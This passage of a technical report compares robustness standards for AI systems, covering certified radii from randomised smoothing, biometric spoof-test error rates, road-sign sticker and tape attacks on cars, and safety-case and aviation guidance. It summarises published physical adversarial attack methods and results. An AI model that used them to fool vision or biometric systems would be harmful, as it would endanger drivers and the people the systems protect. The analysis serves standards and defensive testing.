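Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each value. If $f$ gives the answer A on a share of the noisy copies of at least $p_A$, and $p_A$ is more than one half, then $g$ keeps the answer A under every alteration shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. $R$ is called the certified radius.

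This works because an alteration of length $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$. For small $r$ the old and new clouds largely overlap, so an answer that was common in the old cloud cannot be rare in the new one. In the worst case, $f$ has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and the probability of A falls to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma\big)$, which stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $R$. Every other classifier with the same $p_A$ gives A at least this probability, so the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the model.

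The tester estimates $p_A$ by sampling. If the network classifies all 299 noisy copies of a photograph as "cracked", $p_A$ is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. The tester must use a separate sample to decide which answer to test. With $\sigma=0.25$, the certified radius is $0.25\times 2.33\approx 0.58$. A change of this size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, alters each value by about 2.7 brightness steps.

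The usual attack limit of 8 steps per value allows a change with a total length of up to 1.74. To certify that length with the same noise, the tester would need the classifier to give the same answer on nearly two trillion noisy copies of each picture. Noise three times as strong would bring the number back to 299, but the classifier would then have to recognise a crack under noise with a standard deviation of three quarters of the full brightness range. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. A change of that length could alter one value by half the brightness scale, or all 150,528 values by about a third of a step each.

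The method works for networks far too large for a verifier, but it has two drawbacks for a buyer. The guarantee covers only $g$, so the product must run the network on many noisy copies for every decision. There is also a small chance, here 5% per photograph, that the sample was misleading and the certificate is wrong. Draft Part 3 does not list randomised smoothing, but the method would be easier to standardise than many of those it does list, because it has a defined procedure and a calculable error rate.

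### What a narrow claim is worth

A local proof shows that a classifier's answer about an old photograph is stable, but a buyer wants to know whether the classifier will be right about the next weld. When ISO/IEC proposed Part 2, they argued that a network's performance on some inputs need not represent its performance on others, and that formal methods can prove properties "on whole domains and not just isolated inputs". In the published standard, they acknowledge that local properties are more commonly verified and that the resulting guarantees do not extend to other samples. Photographs of two different welds differ by far more than two brightness steps, so a new photograph will almost never fall inside a region already verified.

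The complaint is right about any single proof, but proofs on a random sample of inputs support a wider claim. If a laboratory draws 1,000 photographs at random from site A's production, and a verifier proves that the classifier's answer is correct and stable for 600 of them, then the same will hold for roughly 57% to 63% of site A's future photographs, at 95% confidence. This estimate covers new inputs, but only those from site A, and like an attack test, it cannot expose the lamp.

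Verifiers can sometimes handle larger changes than pixel noise. In one group of VNN-COMP problems, a classifier of handwritten digits is joined to a second network that slants the digits, and the task is to prove that the classifier stays correct over a range of slants. A weld laboratory could do the same with a network that imitates changes in lighting. The proof would apply to real changes in lighting only as far as that network imitates them accurately.

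The series also covers only neural networks. The AI Act applies equally to a program that ranks job applicants with decision trees, so JTC 21 could not rely on ISO/IEC 24029 for the whole of Article 15 even if every part had thresholds. This limit comes mostly from the documents' scope, since the calculation with 299 trials and the theorem behind randomised smoothing hold for any classifier that a tester can run.

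A verified claim is narrow but leaves very little to interpretation. It specifies a particular network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and anyone with the file can rerun a verifier. VNN-COMP already uses common file formats for this. The latest version of VNN-LIB, the format for properties, has a formal grammar, and most tools in the 2026 contest could handle most of the problems written in it. A standard could require providers to submit their robustness claims in such a format, which would define the property and the domain more precisely than any sentence in Article 15 or in draft Part 3.

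A claim of proven robustness deserves more weight when people can specify the right answer for a whole region of inputs. They can do this for an approaching aircraft, so a proof can rule out a dangerous mistake throughout that region. Without such a specification for photographs of welds, a proof gives only a lower limit on robust accuracy, which attack tests don't provide, and the laboratory still has to test the classifier at a second factory.

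## Biometric recognition: a standard that measures resistance to fakes

Biometric systems recognise people by physical traits such as faces, fingerprints, irises and voices. An impostor can try to fool one by holding up a photograph, wearing a mask or pressing a false fingertip on the sensor. ISO/IEC 30107-3, first published in 2017, sets out how to measure resistance to such attacks without requiring a proof of robustness or a limit on pixel changes. The tester makes several kinds of fake, presents each one many times, and counts how often the system accepts it.

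### An error rate for each kind of fake

ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), the current edition, defines a presentation attack by its goal, which is to interfere with the system's operation. The attacker may be an impostor who wants to pass as someone else or a "concealer" who wants to avoid recognition. The definition sets no limit on how far a fake may differ from a real biometric trait, and it covers deliberate damage to one's own fingertips.

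Fakes made by one method from different people's traits form a "species", such as all the false fingerprints cast from one material by one recipe. If a tester presents species $k$ to the detector $N_k$ times, and the detector takes it for genuine $A_k$ times, the attack presentation classification error rate is

$$\text{APCER}_k=\frac{A_k}{N_k}.$$

Its counterpart, the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), is the share of genuine presentations that the detector rejects as attacks. A buyer needs both figures, because a detector that rejects every presentation has an APCER of zero.

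These two rates measure only the detector. For a complete system that checks identity, ISO/IEC use the share of impostor attacks that the system accepts. A fake then has to get past the detector and also resemble its victim closely enough for the software to match them, so a crude mask may fail even if the detector is poor.

### Why the average misleads

In this invented example, a laboratory presents five kinds of fake to two face-recognition systems, 150 times each.

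| Kind of fake | Accepted by system A | Accepted by system B |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 0 (0%) | 9 (6.0%) |
| Photograph on a screen | 0 (0%) | 10 (6.7%) |
| Video on a screen | 1 (0.7%) | 9 (6.0%) |
| Paper mask | 0 (0%) | 10 (6.7%) |
| Silicone mask | 36 (24%) | 10 (6.7%) |
| **Average** | **4.9%** | **6.4%** |
| **Worst kind** | **24%** | **6.7%** |

System A has the better average, but anyone who learns of its weakness will wear a silicone mask and get in about one time in four. The average also depends on which fakes the tester includes. If the tester added ten more kinds of fake that system A always detects, its average would fall to 1.6%, but the mask would still work about one time in four.

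ISO/IEC therefore have evaluators rate each species separately. To summarise the attacks of a given difficulty, they take the rate of the most successful species:

$$\text{APCER}_{AP}=\max_{k\in K_{AP}}\text{APCER}_k,$$

where $K_{AP}$ is the set of species that an attacker of that ability could use. The weld classifier's error on its worst subgroup follows the same logic, with the difference that an attacker seeks out the worst case on purpose.

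Buyers cannot always choose a system by its worst result alone. ISO/IEC point out that a system that never detects one kind of fake may still be the better choice if something else keeps attackers from using that kind. For instance, a guard beside an airport gate might notice a silicone mask, but nobody is watching a customer who opens a bank account from home. A buyer can only judge this from the separate results for each kind of fake, so the report should include them all.

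### Whose pass mark?

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers how to test and report, and leaves the acceptable error rates to whoever uses it. *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), a summary by the testing laboratory iBeta, shows how a laboratory can set its own limit. Its "Level 2" test of a detector used ten people, five species (kinds of fake) and 750 presentations, and allowed 1% of the attacks to succeed. If that limit applied to the total, all seven permitted successes could come from one species, such as one kind of mask, which would then have succeeded in 4.7% of its 150 presentations.

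The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies sign-in technology, has published a much fuller set of rules, the *FIDO Biometrics Requirements*. The limits below come from version 4.1 (2025).

| Certification | Attacks accepted, each kind | Attacks accepted, all kinds together | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component for signing in, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% | No limit | 7% (1) or 5% (1+) |
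| Component for signing in, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% | No limit | 7% (2) or 5% (2+) |
| Face check for remote identity verification | 7% | 4% | 7% or 5%, depending on level and type of identity document image |

The laboratory selects six easier and eight harder kinds of fake, recruits 15 people, and makes one fake of each kind for each person (210 in all). It presents every fake ten times, which gives 150 attacks per kind. At most 22 of these may succeed under the 15% limit, and at most 10 under the 7% limit. System B would meet the 7% limit on each of its five kinds but fail the 4% limit for remote identity checks. System A fails at every level because of the silicone mask.

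Two of the FIDO Alliance's rules would suit other AI standards. First, the vendor must fix the system's decision threshold and use the same setting for fakes and for genuine users, so the system cannot be strict in one test and lenient in the other. Second, four of the eight harder kinds of fake must suit the technology under test, so the test includes a limited version of the adaptive attacker from the image experiments.

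The Alliance has changed its percentages several times. A draft of January 2018 let any one kind of fake succeed almost half the time, as long as most kinds stayed below 20%. Version 2.0 tightened the limit to 7% in August 2020. It also allowed the system to reject 5% of genuine users, up from 3% in an early draft. A year later the Alliance added the 15% limit as a lower level. An industry group can evidently agree on numbers, use them and change them, which has not yet happened with the AI Act's robustness standard.

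The FIDO Alliance limits a remote identity check to five transactions. If each attempt with a fake succeeds 7% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker with five attempts has a 30% chance of getting in ($1-0.93^5$). At a 15% success rate, the chance is 56%. This risk may be tolerable for a phone, since the thief also needs the phone and a fake of its owner's face, but it is harder to defend for a bank that never meets its customers.

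### What 150 failed attacks establish

If none of the 150 silicone masks gets through, the laboratory can claim a success rate below 2% at 95% confidence, using the calculation for trials without a failure. At the 80% confidence that the FIDO Alliance uses for its other error rates, the limit would be about 1.1%. For fakes, the Alliance applies no confidence margin and only counts successes. A product that just passes, with ten successes, could have a true rate of up to about 11% at 95% confidence.

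The requirement to pass on all 14 kinds partly compensates for this. A product with a true rate of 5% on every kind would stay within ten successes per kind across all 14 only about one time in seven, so the Alliance expects vendors to build in a margin.

These calculations assume 150 independent attacks, but the laboratory makes only 15 masks. If each mask either always works or never does, ten attempts with it amount to one trial, and 15 trials without a success support only the claim that the attack success rate is below 18%. The correct upper limit lies between 2% and 18%, depending on how much the attempts with one mask vary. ISO/IEC therefore relate the uncertainty to the number of fakes and the number of people. Testing 50 people with three attempts each would give better evidence from the same 150 attacks, but the laboratory would have to make 50 masks.

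The result also depends on who made the masks. ISO/IEC warn that a different tester may get a higher or lower rate, and that laboratories will not necessarily reproduce each other's results.

### Scoring the attacker's effort

A printed photograph takes a few minutes to make and a convincing mask may take an expert weeks, so a buyer given one success rate for both would not know how difficult each attack is. Under the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, evaluators score the time, skill, equipment and knowledge of the product that an attack requires, and use the scores to place it on a scale of "attack potential". A laboratory can then report the highest success rate among the attacks at each level.

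The ISO/IEC 19989 series adapts this framework to biometrics. Its part on fakes, *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems — Part 3*, dates from 2020, and a working group has drafted a replacement.

Commercial tests use cruder limits. iBeta's Level 2 test allowed up to $300 of material for each kind of fake. A spending limit is easy to audit but is a poor measure of an attacker's ability, because a skilled mask-maker can do more with $50 than a beginner can with $300. The FIDO Alliance concentrates on attacks that need minimal expertise, so its 7% figure doesn't show how well a system resists skilled attackers.

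Drafters of adversarial tests for other AI systems could borrow the attack potential scale. They have to decide how long a laboratory should attack a model and with what knowledge, and the scale lets them state that choice in terms evaluators already use. The scores need regular review, because an attack that took an expert months to devise may take a beginner an afternoon once somebody publishes the method.

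### Fakes that the developer has not seen

The FIDO Alliance requires the laboratory to give the vendor the recipes and materials for the selected fakes "well in advance of testing". This is fair to the vendor, who can also check that the fakes are properly made. But it also lets the vendor train the detector on the same kinds of fake used in the test. A pass is therefore good evidence that the detector resists those 14 kinds, but weak evidence that it resists any other kind.

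ISO/IEC even doubt that a representative set of fakes can exist. Small changes in thickness, moisture or mixture can alter how a false fingerprint affects the detector, so a tester could define tens of thousands of species of fake from current materials. Even testing all of them would not cover new materials. A detector facing a new kind of fake is therefore in the same position as the weld classifier at site B.

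An independent test by the US standards institute NIST shows how much detection depends on the kind of fake. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested software that looks for fakes in ordinary two-dimensional images. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that the test covered 82 algorithms and that combining several improved the results.

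Two vendors' accounts of their own scores suggest that some fakes are much harder to detect than others. One vendor had an attack error rate near zero on printed photographs and screen replays, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among 'extremely accurate' leaders in NIST PAD test*. Another claimed to be one of only three vendors whose algorithms rejected fewer than 5% of genuine users in the test on realistic silicone masks, according to Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*. Vendors choose which results to advertise, so these are not a fair sample. A poor score on masks also does not prove that the algorithm failed because the masks were unfamiliar, since a good mask may be hard to detect even after training on many others. Products with extra sensors may also do better than software that only analyses a flat image.

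Organisers of the LivDet fingerprint competitions have tried to test directly how well detectors handle unfamiliar conditions. According to the *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (2022), they kept introducing new scanners, materials and ways of making fakes across the seven editions from 2009 to 2021. In *LivDet2023* (2023), the organisers gave entrants only genuine fingerprints to train on and included data from two undisclosed sensors to test whether the models would generalise. For the 2025 edition, the University of Cagliari supplied no training data and required entrants to declare what they had used.

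A certification scheme could copy this by withholding the recipes for, for example, two of the 14 kinds until the day of the test and reporting those results separately. Attackers don't announce their recipes either, though vendors would complain that they could not prepare. The main drawback is that products tested in different years would be harder to compare, because they would be tested against different fakes. A secret recipe loses most of its value once a vendor has seen it, so laboratories would need a steady supply of new ones.

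### Video that never passes the camera

In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a picture or video into the system's data stream as if the camera had just captured it. The video may be an old recording or a deepfake (AI-generated imagery of a real person). ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the capture device, so it does not cover injected video. A deepfake played on a screen in front of the camera is still a presentation attack, and the FIDO Alliance added such videos to its tests in 2023.

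Better detection at the camera helped to create this problem. Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* reports that modern detectors easily recognise a face on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. For its face checks, the FIDO Alliance adds a process requirement to a scheme that otherwise counts successful attacks. Vendors must document their protection against injection, and the laboratory checks the documents.

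The European standards body CEN has published a technical specification for testing, CEN/TS 18099. Vendors report their results against it using the same two rates. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection* reports that one product had an attack error rate of 0% and rejected 1.3% of genuine users, but it doesn't give the number of attacks tested. A buyer needs that number to judge how reliable the 0% is.

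Percentages are also less suited to injection attacks than to masks. Specialists in information security want a yes-or-no answer, "did I get in or not?", as one of them explains in Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. They have good reason to, because software can repeat an injection with almost no effort. If 1% of attempts succeed and a bank allows five per account, an attacker who tries 1,000 accounts gets into about 49. An attacker who finds a dependable route past the defences may succeed every time, and an average over the routes the laboratory tried would not reveal this.

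ISO and IEC formed a joint group of biometrics and security experts to write an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, which is still a working draft. According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, the draft builds on the European text and will probably weight attacks by complexity, much as the Common Criteria do. The scope in ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* includes tests with genuine users but excludes evaluating cryptographic mechanisms. This omits an important defence, because if the camera signs its images, the system could refuse any video that lacks a valid signature. Other standards may cover the cryptography, but a buyer would need both results to judge the product.

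A separate proposal for testing deepfake detectors, ISO/IEC's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, says that technical and evaluation standards are "notably lacking". It is meant to provide consistent datasets, which would make products comparable but would become outdated as deepfake generators improve.

European rules are moving ahead of the international standards. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports that providers of legally recognised trust services, such as electronic signatures, face a deadline at the end of 2026 for tests against presentation and injection attacks. Yet the people who must rely on those tests may not understand them. A proposal described in Biometric Update's *Paravision proposes Kantara discussion group on biometric injection attacks* says there is "no shared way of talking about injection attacks".

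The size of the threat is uncertain too. Biometric Update's *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow* cites a market report that forecasts more than 300 million attacks in 2028, after growth of about 57% a year. Biometric Update had earlier cited the same report as forecasting a total of over 4 billion by 2028. These forecasts conflict, because annual attacks that grew at that rate to reach 300 million would total less than 1 billion, so neither number is a sound basis for a pass mark.

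### Applying the method to other systems

The biometric method could also be useful outside biometrics, for example in testing the weld classifier. A laboratory could list ways a welder might get a cracked weld past the model, such as leaving the lamp off, choosing a steep angle or dirtying the surface. It could then photograph 15 cracked welds ten times with each trick and report the highest miss rate for any trick. With the lamp off, the model would miss the crack in about 112 of the 150 photographs. A definition of an attack based on the attacker's goal includes leaving the lamp off, which the draft European cybersecurity standard might exclude.

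The method suits attacks that people can describe as a recipe and carry out by hand. Physical fakes also take effort to make and present, which limits how often an attacker can try. Neither is true of attacks on pixel values, because the attacker computes a new alteration for each model and picture. A low worst-case rate over a fixed list of such attacks would be weak evidence of robustness unless somebody had adapted the attacks to the model.

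The FIDO Alliance can also add new fakes to its test without issuing a new edition of the rules. Its requirements fix how many kinds of attack are tested, the number of attempts and the limits, while laboratories choose the actual fakes and the Alliance's secretariat approves them. An AI standard that copied this arrangement should require each certificate to list the kinds of attack tested and the date, so that buyers can tell which newer kinds the product was not tested against.

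## Road signs and automated driving: an attack on a component and the safety of a vehicle

Anyone can put a sticker on a road sign, and many cars now read signs with a camera and a neural network. Since 2017 researchers have repeatedly made such networks misread altered signs. The early experiments attacked a classifier on its own, while later ones attacked a car that contains one. When one team tried three of the most promising attacks on four production cars, 28 of the 30 combinations they tested had no effect.

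### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed black and white stickers that make a classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. A pattern computed for a single photograph may stop working when the camera moves. They therefore searched for an alteration $\delta$ that works on average over many photographs $x_i$ of the sign, taken from different distances and angles:

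$$\min_\delta\;\lambda\,\|M\delta\|+N(\delta)+\mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\delta)),\,y^*\big)\Big].$$

The loss $J$ is small when the model $f$ gives the answer $y^*$ that the attacker wants. The mask $M$ confines the alteration to patches that resemble graffiti, $T_i$ moves and turns these patches along with the sign, and $N$ penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The first term favours small alterations but sets no fixed limit on their size, whereas the CIFAR-10 tests limit pixel changes.

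The team photographed the altered signs from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to one side. They also filmed the signs on a smartphone while driving towards them at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame.

| Classifier | Alteration | Success from fixed positions | Success in frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| US signs (91% accurate) | Printed poster over the sign | 100% | 100% |
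| US signs | Black and white stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| US signs | Stickers in the form of graffiti | 66.7% | Not reported |
| German signs with US stop signs added (95.7% accurate) | Black and white stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

"Success" here means that the model gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen. Eykholt and colleagues achieved these high rates on classifiers they had built themselves and whose weights they knew, using pictures they had cropped by hand so that the sign filled the frame. When they cropped the pictures at random, the success rate with the black and white stickers fell to 70% on the US classifier and 60% on the other. The models still gave some wrong answer at least 90% of the time.

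A moving car's camera captures whole scenes, not cropped pictures of signs, so the car needs a detector, a network that finds the signs in the scene. A reply published in October 2017 gave its result in its title, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Eykholt's group soon reported that an improved version of their method could fool a detector.

### Two inches of tape on a production car

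*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. In February 2020 the security company McAfee described an attack that also changed a car's speed. Its researchers used two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye camera systems. They stuck about two inches of black tape across the middle of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, and the system read the limit as 85.

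On these cars, a driver could double-tap the cruise-control lever to set the speed to the limit the camera had read. When the researchers did this, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and they braked. The attack therefore depended on an old camera, a particular cruise-control feature and a driver who used it without noticing the number on the display. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newer camera did not misread the sign, though McAfee called its testing of that vehicle very limited.

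The researchers had earlier built their own classifier and connected it to a webcam. It coped well with stickers in random places, and only four stickers in particular positions made it misclassify signs. They started the Tesla tests with the same four stickers and removed them one at a time, until a single strip of tape was enough, which made the Teslas easier to fool than their own classifier.

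### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US. They tested three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector, including one from Eykholt's group. Because the cars' software is secret, they computed each sticker pattern on two public detection models and hoped it would also work on the cars. Two cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which made five pairs of car and sign. With three methods and two detection models for each pair, there were 30 combinations.

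For each combination, the team drove past the altered sign three times on an empty rooftop car park, at 5 mph in afternoon sun. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars recognised every unaltered sign. The attack succeeded on all three runs for two of the 30 combinations and never for the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the methods' developers' own tests on unfamiliar models.

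Three runs are too few to show whether any single combination works. An attack that works 63% of the time would fail three times in a row about one time in twenty. The overall result is much stronger evidence, because so many different combinations failed. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign reader, and one used a method that had worked on unfamiliar models only 18.9% of the time in its developers' tests. A low average success rate therefore does not show that a particular car resists these attacks.

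### How a memory for signs changes the result

To find out why most attacks failed, Wang and colleagues showed each parked car an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. These cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed its position, while ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds of last detecting it.

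If a car needs only one correct reading to register a sign, an attacker who wants to hide the sign must succeed every time the car could recognise it. Suppose there are five such moments, independent of each other, and the attack works 80% of the time at each. The sign then stays hidden with probability $0.8^5$, or 33%. An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once. With a 20% chance at each of the five moments, the probability of at least one success is $1-0.8^5$, or 67%.

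For the general case, Wang and colleagues divide the approach of length $d$ into $n$ stretches and measure the share of frames $f_i$ in which the attack works in each. If the car travels at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to store a sign, the two success rates are

$$\text{hiding}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)},\qquad \text{appearing}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}.$$

They then recalculated the strength of the three hiding attacks on public models whose weights the attacker knows.

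| Hiding attack | Frames fooled | Success allowing for memory | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (Eykholt's group) | 56.8% | 6.6% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 0 of 10 |

The RP2 attack succeeded in nearly every frame taken from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10% of frames taken from between 5 and 10 metres, so the car would normally still recognise the sign once it got that close.

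Memory probably explains much of the gap between the laboratory and the road, but not all of it, because the one car without memory also resisted every attack and the one car that the attacks fooled has it. The low test speed may also have helped the cars resist. A car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph. If an attack works 90% of the time in each second, and the car needs one second to store a sign, the formula gives the attack a success rate of about 9% at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. The rooftop results may therefore understate the risk on a real street.

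The same memory makes false signs more dangerous. SIB has a hiding version and an appearing version. When success was counted by frames and the attacker knew the model, the hiding version was about three times as effective as the appearing version. When memory was taken into account, the appearing version succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding version 45.1%. False signs are also practical to make. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) describes a commercial driver-assistance device that reported a traffic sign projected from a drone.

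### A model, a perception system and a vehicle

A robustness requirement can apply to the sign classifier, to the perception system that finds signs and combines many frames, or to the whole vehicle. A system can pass its test even if the model in it fails, as most of the rooftop runs suggest. A good result for the model does not show that the system is safe either, because the detector, the memory or the cruise control can introduce failures that the model's test did not cover. For example, a car might correctly read a 70 mph sign that applies only to the neighbouring road and speed up, with every component working as specified.

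Car makers have reason to stress the safety of the whole vehicle. In a statement in Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020), a company argued that autonomous vehicles "will not rely on sensing alone" and will also use other data, such as crowd-sourced maps. This is a fair objection to predicting crashes from a classifier's error rate. But because it is a claim about the vehicle, the manufacturer needs to support it with tests of the vehicle with the map installed.

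Testing only whole vehicles would be too slow. Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car for three runs of each sign, and estimated that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, and the light would change in that time. A laboratory can test a classifier on thousands of pictures in the same period. Suppliers also need a requirement for the part they sell. According to McAfee, Mobileye's camera system was in over 40 million vehicles by 2020, and its developers cannot test every car that uses it.

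### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional-safety series, deals with malfunctions. A camera that misreads a taped sign as 85 has no broken part, and its software runs as built. Such a weakness is a "functional insufficiency", which ISO 21448 covers. That standard applies where safety depends on sensors and algorithms giving a correct picture of the surroundings, as in emergency braking or automated driving.

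ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. In the free preview, ISO says it is "not possible" to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because uses of AI vary and the technology changes quickly. Manufacturers instead build an assurance argument for each project, a structured case that the AI components are safe enough. They use the other standards to identify hazards at the vehicle level, then derive requirements for the AI.

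The document has clauses on how to do this, including how to define the range of inputs, limit dangerous outputs, and choose metrics and thresholds. ISO's August 2024 draft covered distribution shift, robust learning and "verifying feature selection" in an informative annex, which sets no requirements. The last of these comes closest to a check for shortcuts, judging by its title. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it.

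### From a safety goal to an error rate

A manufacturer could derive a numerical requirement for a sign classifier from a safety goal, as in this invented example. The goal is that an automated car should not speed as a result of misreading a speed-limit sign. Someone first decides how often this may happen, for instance once in 10 million signs. No calculation can supply that figure, because it depends on how much risk people will accept from a machine.

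The car obeys the lower of two speed limits, one from its camera system and one from a stored map. In a survey, the map's limit was too high for one sign in 1,000. If the two sources fail independently, the camera system can read the limit too high for one sign in 10,000 and the car will obey too high a limit for only one in 10 million ($1/1{,}000\times 1/10{,}000$). Independence is doubtful, however. Roadworks make the map out of date and also bring in temporary signs, which may be dirty or crooked, so both sources may fail in the same places.

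The camera system accepts a new speed limit only if three separate readings of the sign agree. The classifier gives too high a limit in any one reading with probability $p$. If errors are independent, all three readings are too high with probability $p^3$, so $p$ can be as high as 4.6% while keeping that probability within 0.01%. If the cause of one error produces the same error in every reading, as tape on the sign may do, all three are too high with probability $p$, so $p$ can be at most 0.01%.

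| Level | Requirement | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Speeds after a misreading at most once in 10 million signs | Judgement about acceptable risk |
| Map | Limit too high for at most 1 sign in 1,000 | Measurement |
| Perception system | Reads too high for at most 1 sign in 10,000 | Calculation, after a judgement that map and camera fail independently |
| Sign classifier | Reads too high in at most 0.01% to 4.6% of looks | Calculation, after a judgement about how often looks fail together |

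The judgement about repeated looks changes the classifier's requirement by a factor of more than 400, and with it the size of the test. A laboratory that wants 95% confidence and sees no errors needs to test 64 independent signs for the lenient limit and about 30,000 for the strict one. Somebody must also decide whether to include signs that are worn, seen at night or half hidden by a branch, because a test of clean signs in daylight supports claims only about those conditions.

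Even the strict limit does not protect against signs altered with tape. If vandals alter one sign in a million and the classifier misreads every altered sign, those errors use up only a hundredth of the permitted total. The classifier could still pass, even though every car that meets an altered sign would have only its map to rely on. A manufacturer needs a separate requirement for altered signs, and the biometric rule of reporting the worst result for any kind of fake would suit it well. Other hazards also need their own chains. For example, taking the lower of two speed limits does not protect against a false 25 mph sign on a motorway, which could make the car brake sharply in front of a lorry.

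### The UN rules of 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists it as number 185. The forum also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation.

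Neither contains a number like those in the sign example. The drafting group's Japanese co-chair said in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). The technical regulation does require manufacturers to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Amendments proposed in June would have manufacturers document the limits of their simulation tools.

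This approach suits a vehicle better than a fixed list of altered signs, because the list would soon be out of date and the car may rely on its map to guard against such signs. It leaves the thresholds to the manufacturer, much as Article 9 of the AI Act does. But under the UN Regulation, an approval authority judges the safety case, whereas most providers of the AI systems in Annex III assess their own systems.

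Monitoring could reveal problems that nobody had anticipated in testing, such as a new kind of sticker. A car doesn't register a misread sign as an error, so the manufacturer would need to record disagreements between the camera and the map. The UN regulates vehicle cybersecurity separately, and a taped sign is an awkward case for such rules because the attacker never touches the car or its software.

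How strict the regulation is in practice will depend on what evidence the authorities accept. Guidance on interpreting it was still in draft when the forum voted, and a revised text was due in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). China's representative had already announced a national regulation with more detailed provisions. Authorities elsewhere could ask for the same detail by requiring each safety case to include a derivation like the one above that marks each judgement and gives the reasons for it.

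## Aviation: a requirement to state how well a model will generalise

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers of machine-learning systems for aviation to quantify how well their models generalise. In its guidance, EASA asks them to set a limit on the difference between a model's error rate in development and its error rate in operation, and to confirm that limit with a test. Statisticians have long known how to calculate such limits, but they have to assume that future flights will resemble the test data, which no amount of test data can prove.

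### From two joint reports to a list of objectives

EASA developed the approach with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that specialises in autonomous flight. EASA published their first joint report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, in 2020. One system they studied guides a landing aircraft by finding the runway in camera images. A second report followed in 2021. According to EASA, it covered topics left out of the first and was meant to prepare for the first applications. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) is a reissue of the second report with a new appendix.

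The reports address the problem that the usual checks on aviation software establish little about what a neural network will do, because its behaviour comes from its training data. Engineers derive conventional software from written requirements and check the code against them. If they do this carefully enough, authorities accept that the risk of a dangerous error is low, without asking how often the software fails.

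In March 2024 EASA turned its work with Daedalean into objectives in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02). The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, and excludes models that keep learning in service. The objectives are not law, but applicants can use them to prepare for approval. Several objectives concern generalisation and robustness.

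| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DA-03 | Define the parameters of the operating domain |
| LM-04 | "Provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" |
| LM-09 | Measure the trained model's performance on the test data |
| LM-11 | Analyse whether training gives a stable result, for example when some training data change |
| LM-12 | Verify that the trained model is stable under expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout the domain |
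| LM-13 | Verify that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions |
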